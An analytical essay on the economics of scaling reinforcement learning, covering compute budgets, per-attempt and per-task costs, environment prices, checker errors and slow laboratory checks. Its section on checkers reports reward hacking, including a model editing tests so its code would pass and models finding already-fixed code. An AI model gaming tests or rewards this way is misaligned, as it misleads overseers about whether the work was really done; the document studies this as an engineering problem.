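OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. A new model from any leading company probably has a different base model, more compute, new tasks and checkers, and a better training method. If all of these change and a score rises by 40 points, outsiders can't tell how many points more compute alone would have added. The controlled experiments suggest that any of the other changes could matter a lot, as new tasks did for the model that Zeng and colleagues trained.

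Differences in how leading models rank across subjects hint that the choice of tasks matters for them too. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an overall index and separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. In *AI in math* (2026), Astra has the highest overall score, at 166, and a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If general compute alone explained the scores, the overall leader should tend to lead in both subjects. However, the gaps are small, and companies could produce the same pattern by dividing their compute differently between subjects.

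Benchmark histories also leave out how rarely a model succeeded before it improved. A score of zero on a problem could mean a pass rate of one in 50 or one in a billion, and only the lower rate would test the sceptics' argument. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4. It solved six problems each time, but only four were the same, so each run included failures on problems the model could sometimes solve. The pass rates on such problems are close to the middle range, where reinforcement learning works best. Nobody has published enough attempts to show how many of the problems that models later solved had started near that range.

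A company could answer much of this question by training one base model with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute, keeping the tasks, checkers and method the same, and reporting the pass rate on individual hard problems. OpenAI's chart for o1 is the closest a leading company has come to this, but it shows an average score on a school competition and has no numbers on the compute axis.

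## Spending and price records: what compute, tasks and checks cost

AI companies reveal little about individual training runs, but their filings and leaked forecasts show roughly how much they spend on compute. People who build training tasks have described what AI companies pay for those tasks. These records show how large a trillion-dollar programme would be relative to current spending, and what it would have to buy besides compute.

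### A trillion dollars of compute

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, largely on data centres and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that this was 84% more than a year earlier, and that the four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could spend as much as $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). But the data centres also run AI models for customers and do ordinary cloud computing, and these totals don't show how much of the capacity will go to training.

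OpenAI's forecasts are more informative. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030. By July it had raised this to about $750 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Quartz (2026). A presentation from the same month puts compute and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the February and July figures may not cover the same things, so part of the increase may reflect different definitions. OpenAI has also not contracted for all of this spending. Bernstein analysts estimate that its disclosed contracts total $614 billion through 2030 if everything goes to plan (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*).

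About two thirds of AI companies' compute spending seems to go to developing models. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030. Nearly $440 billion of that is for training, including $32 billion in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Neither breakdown separates reinforcement learning from pretraining. If half of OpenAI's training budget went to reinforcement learning, which is only an assumption, that would be about $220 billion through 2030.

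Adding OpenAI's spending to that of the cloud companies would count some costs twice. OpenAI rents computing capacity from Microsoft and Amazon, so its payments help cover the cost of data centres already in their totals.

A trillion dollars spent only on reinforcement learning with checkable tasks would exceed OpenAI's whole five-year compute forecast and be about 31 times what OpenAI planned to spend on all training in 2026. Explicit arguments that this much would be enough are hard to find. Dylan Patel and a co-author known as AJ come fairly close in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 report for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They say that reinforcement learning "could be the last paradigm needed before AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and expect companies to put many billions of dollars into it. But they name no sufficient budget, and much of the report covers obstacles that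 money alone doesn't remove, such as badly designed rewards.

Anthropic's plans are closer to the broad reading of "compute alone". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's stock-market filing that its core business plan is to have AI systems improve AI systems. He puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The filing redacts the total, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites outside estimates of $518 billion and $807 billion, made on different bases. Commitments of this size show that Anthropic expects compute to pay off, but they aren't evidence that it expects reinforcement learning to solve every checkable task. Anthropic says customers already want more computing capacity than it has, so it could need much of the new capacity to serve them.

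Using 31 times the compute would add about 33 steps to the longest task within reach of the model in the earlier example, which gets 90% of steps right. It would add about 15 points to a benchmark score that rises by ten points with each tenfold increase in compute. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt roughly equates a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) with half a year of AI progress. At that rate, a 31-fold increase would be worth about 15 months. These are crude calculations of three different things. They all suggest a substantial gain, but far less than a task with a pass rate of one in 10^20 would need.

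Companies also can't turn money into compute immediately. Microsoft cut its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Financing is another limit. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI expects $840 billion in revenue between 2026 and 2030 and a compute bill slightly larger than that. By December 2026 the company was on track to burn $45 billion in cash that year, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Investors would have to provide a trillion dollars for training, and they would expect to get it back.

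### What an attempt costs

Greenblatt guesses that one long attempt by a model at a hard, many-step software task costs between $0.10 and $1. He supposes a developer might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at the task in a training run, so the compute for one task would cost $10 to $1,000. He says he isn't sure of the exact numbers.

The founders of Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks, arrived at a higher price per attempt. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the $15 that xAI charged customers for a million tokens of output from its model Grok 4. They say a typical attempt at an advanced training task was already about 100,000 tokens long in August 2025, and they expected it to reach 500,000 within a year. With 64 attempts per task, the cost is

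500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per task in one training run

They then assume that a developer uses each task five times, in research and in training models for release, which brings the total to $2,400. The table compares these estimates.

| Estimate | Attempts | Cost per attempt | One use | Five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, low | 100 | $0.10 | $10 | $50 |
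| Greenblatt, high | 1,000 | $1 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Mechanize, August 2025 | 64 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| Mechanize, a year later | 64 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| The same with 16 attempts | 16 | $7.50 | $120 | $600 |

The last row is there because Erdil and colleagues attribute the figure of 64 attempts per question to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek used 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and only 16 when it trained R1-Zero. The right number varies between developers, and a fourfold difference in it changes the total fourfold.

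The price per token is also debatable. Erdil and colleagues use the price customers pay, because a developer that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output. This is reasonable if customers would buy everything the developer can produce, but a developer with idle chips would pay only the cost of running them, which can be far lower. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers. At that ratio, an attempt priced at $7.50 would cost about $1.10 to produce, close to the top of Greenblatt's range.

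The price of an attempt may rise or fall. Anthropic says its model Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. If the same saving applied to training, a fixed budget would buy about 1.7 times as many attempts. But Erdil and colleagues cite Epoch AI's observation that attempts were getting five times longer each year, which would outweigh several such savings.

### What a task costs

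Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to put $2,400 of compute into a task that cost $100 to make. A cheap task tends to cover a narrow skill and reward the wrong things, so training on it wastes much of the compute. They predicted that within about a year AI companies would pay "a few thousand dollars per task" when training their flagship models. They also expected companies to move from tasks that programs or low-paid contractors produce in bulk to tasks that experts spend months learning to design.

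Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs building such tasks. Its argument has a gap, because data and compute can complement each other even if a developer doesn't spend the same amount on both. With $2,400 of compute, a $100 task costs $2,500 in all and a $2,400 task costs $4,800. The expensive task is worth buying only if the model learns nearly twice as much from it. That may well be true when the cheap task has a faulty checker, but the essay includes no measurements of how much models learn from tasks at different prices.

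The best public record of actual prices comes from an interview study in Epoch AI's newsletter, which appeared around the start of 2026. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that sell "environments", the software in which a model carries out tasks. Several interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder said $20,000 was possible but rare, and such prices came up for especially complex software tasks. The usual price was still mostly below Mechanize's forecast, although the forecast had about half a year left to run. Many interviewees sell tasks, so they had reason to describe a healthy market but little reason to understate their prices.

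The environment a model practises in can add a lot to the price of a task. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack at around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so if the Slack copy supports 300, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Two founders said a deal costs four to five times as much when the developer wants exclusive rights, which keep the tasks from its competitors.

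Total spending on tasks is still small next to spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. They compare this with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026, and The Decoder later reported $32 billion for OpenAI's training alone. Much of that compute goes to pretraining and to experiments that need no new tasks, so these totals don't refute the prediction that companies will spend about as much on each task as on the compute to train on it.

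Several interviewees preferred tasks that a model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Below that level, an AI company buying a task can't easily tell whether it is hard or impossible. Buyers therefore largely avoid the tasks at the centre of this debate. One interviewee recommended including some tasks with a pass rate of zero, alongside others at 5% and 30%, because the hardest become learnable after some training on the rest. That matches Huang and colleagues' account of how a model progresses from short tasks to long ones.

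### A billion tasks

If training takes $1,000 of compute per task, the top of Greenblatt's range, $1 trillion is enough to train a model on a billion tasks. Building those tasks at $2,000 each would cost $2 trillion, twice as much as the compute. Using them in ten training runs would reduce the building cost to $200 billion per run, but the ten runs would need $10 trillion of compute. A developer with only $1 trillion for compute could instead do ten runs at $100 billion each, all on the same 100 million tasks. Those tasks would cost $200 billion to build, a fifth of the amount spent on compute.

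Reusing tasks ten times may be optimistic, because tasks may become too easy as models improve. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, and Greenblatt expects environments to become obsolete eventually.

At $2,000 each, a billion tasks would also take ten million engineers about a year to build. Greenblatt prices an hour of a decent software engineer's time at $100, so each task represents about 20 hours of work. Producing many similar tasks from one piece of work would reduce the labor, but Zeng and colleagues found that similar tasks don't fully replace varied ones.

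The developer could instead spend the trillion dollars on fewer than a billion tasks and make more attempts at each. The table assumes that each attempt costs $1, checking is free and each task costs $2,000 to build.

| Number of tasks | Attempts at each task | Pass rate that gives one expected success | Cost of building the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $2 trillion |
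| 1 million | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | $2 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | $2 million |

With a billion tasks, the developer can afford only 1,000 attempts at each, so most of the tasks must be ones the model can already solve occasionally. The tasks may also cost more than the compute. With a million tasks, the tasks cost almost nothing compared with the compute, and the developer can use tasks the model solves a thousand times less often. The price of tasks is therefore a serious objection to training a model on everything at once, but a weak objection to training it on a limited number of very hard tasks.

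That choice also has a drawback, since one success per task gives a model very little to learn from, and even repeated successes weren't always enough for Chen and colleagues' small models. A sensible developer would probably mix the two approaches, using many affordable tasks to build general skill and making far more attempts at a few hard ones.

### Ways to make tasks cheaper

AI models could build the tasks for much less than the $2 trillion estimate. T1's automated process already built tasks for command-line work, and its main audit accepted about 39% of the candidates outright. If producing and auditing each candidate cost a hypothetical $20, each accepted task would cost about $51. A billion accepted tasks would then cost about $51 billion, which is small compared with a trillion-dollar compute bill.

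Finding out how hard a new task is can cost more than writing the task. To check that a model passes at least once in 64 attempts, a developer may have to run all 64, which costs $64 at $1 each. Patel and AJ describe this hidden expense in the training of Alibaba's Qwen model. One stage used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs, but the questions had to be new, varied, and as hard as possible without being beyond the model. Finding such questions takes repeated attempts and heavy filtering, so even a small training set can require a lot of compute. A defender of the broad reading can accept this, since the extra work can be done with more compute.

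In a 2025 essay, Greenblatt doubted that AI models would soon build good environments mostly by themselves. He guessed that this would require a model to be 80% reliable on jobs that take a person 24 hours, which might be about three years away. He expected AI help to increase gradually before then, with no sudden threshold. A reader replied that AI-built environments looked like a plausible way for models to improve themselves, and that he had given this too little weight.

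In the same essay, Greenblatt extrapolated that in about three years AI systems would complete half of all self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. By April 2026, he thought they could already do about half of much longer software tasks, provided that these were cheap to check and needed few new ideas. His estimate for environment-building may therefore also be too slow. But it is not easy to check whether an environment is good, because someone has to notice every way in which a model could earn the reward without doing the work. In the preliminary trials by Zeng and colleagues, leading models were still weak at this.

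A second reply is that procedural generation, the method Zeng and colleagues used for their 400 environments, makes each extra problem almost free. Erdil and colleagues object that such problems are less varied and give weaker training signals. Zeng and colleagues' results support both sides, since the generated problems got a stalled model improving again, but only with many hand-designed generators. If a generator costs as much as a high-quality website copy, $300,000, $1 billion would buy about 3,300 generators. That could be a very good use of the money in subjects where someone can write a generator.

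Greenblatt has a different objection to the hope that better tasks will cause a leap. He argues that companies have been improving their reinforcement learning environments all along, and that this helped produce the existing trend. People in the industry sometimes say that the environments used so far have been poor, and that progress will jump once companies get good ones. Each advance seems like a breakthrough to the people working on it, but together the advances have produced fairly steady progress, which would have slowed without them.

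He still expects better environments to matter a great deal, and by his own numbers companies can afford them. A billion dollars buys 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. He is therefore arguing only against a sudden jump, not against continued improvement. His argument also makes past progress weaker evidence for the narrow reading, because part of the apparent return on compute may have come from better tasks. It's unclear how much of the faster progress he reported in 2026 came from better environments, since companies changed many other things at the same time.

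### Why good checkers are expensive

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of a task is resistance to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the designer intended. For example, a model may look up the solution online or, when asked to fix a bug in a project's code, find a later version in which the bug is already fixed. One founder said that closing such loopholes takes a great many rounds of revision. Several interviewees found managing task builders and controlling quality harder than finding experts.

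Designers often learn about a flaw only after a model has exploited it. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was rewarded for lifting the bottom of a red block high above a blue one. It turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the tests in some programming tasks so that its code would pass. Anthropic reduced such behaviour in its next models by improving environments, clarifying rewards and monitoring training. Patel and AJ say this work takes a lot of expertise. Developers therefore usually have to keep spending on a checker after building it, because a more capable model may find loopholes that the last one missed, and they must fix these before using the task again.

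Even checkers that experts have reviewed can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that human reviewers screened for fair tests, and AI companies long used it as a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Epoch AI later rated the benchmark "Flawed".

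OpenAI chose those problems because models did badly on them, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower. But the audit found at least 82 faulty problems, which is at least 16% of the full 500. FrontierMath had similar faults. Experts gave each problem in both benchmarks more attention than a developer could give each of a billion training tasks.

Such errors are a particular problem for hard tasks. Suppose a developer has 10,000 tasks, of which 300 have broken checkers that reject every right answer. Another 300 have working checkers but are so hard that the model has never solved one. The broken tasks are only 3% of the total, but they make up half of those with no successes. If the developer makes a million attempts at each unsolved task, at $1 per attempt, it wastes $300 million on tasks that no model could pass. It can avoid this by having a person solve each task without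 seeing the answer, as one founder recommended to Barber and Denain. That works for a software bug, but not for an open conjecture, which nobody has yet solved.

In the earlier experiments, random checker errors often had a modest measured effect on learning, so a developer doesn't need perfect checkers for tasks that a model solves fairly often. Formal proof checkers are an important exception to the problem, since one reliable program can judge every proof in its language. Most of the difficulty is then in writing the statement that the model has to prove, as the weak specifications in Tan's experiment showed.

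### Checks that take a laboratory or a long wait

If each check were a $1,000 laboratory experiment, checking as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in training would cost $5.3 billion. A company with a trillion dollars could pay for that, or even for a billion such experiments, if there were enough laboratories and staff to do them.

Time is a harder limit. A developer can pay to run all the checks in one training step at once, but the next step must wait for their results. The table shows the waiting time for a run of 10,400 steps (the length of the R1-Zero run) and a run of 100 steps.

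| Time for one check | Waiting time over 10,400 steps | Waiting time over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7 days | 1.7 hours |
| 1 hour | 1.2 years | 4 days |
| 1 day | 28 years | 100 days |
| 30 days | about 850 years | 8 years |

Short runs can be useful, since T1 had already improved a lot after 70 steps. A developer can also use larger batches and fewer steps, so that more experiments run at the same time. This helps only up to a point, because attempts from the same version of the model can't build on each other's results. The developer could also keep training while it waits for results, but those results would then come from attempts by an older version of the model. Patel and AJ point out that long software tasks already cause a milder form of this problem, because longer attempts slow down each round of training.

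A simulation or a trained predictor can sometimes give a result in seconds, so that compute replaces most of the real experiments. The developer would still need some experiments to find the predictor's errors, especially when successes are so rare that false accepts can outnumber them. SpannerSampling, the algorithm by Foster and colleagues, could also reduce the number of experiments needed if its assumptions hold.

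Wei's second condition for an easily verified task is that a check takes seconds. This limit is convenient but strict, since a ten-minute test suite adds little time when each attempt takes several hours. A better criterion is whether the checks or the attempts determine how much training costs and how long it takes. By that measure, a $50 human review of a $1 attempt is not an easy check, even if it takes only a few minutes. Waiting six months to see whether a forecast comes true isn't one either, although looking up the outcome costs nothing. A day-long laboratory test that costs $1,000 is both too expensive and too slow. The claim that compute can make checkable tasks learnable doesn't cover such tasks unless someone first finds a faster and cheaper way to check them.
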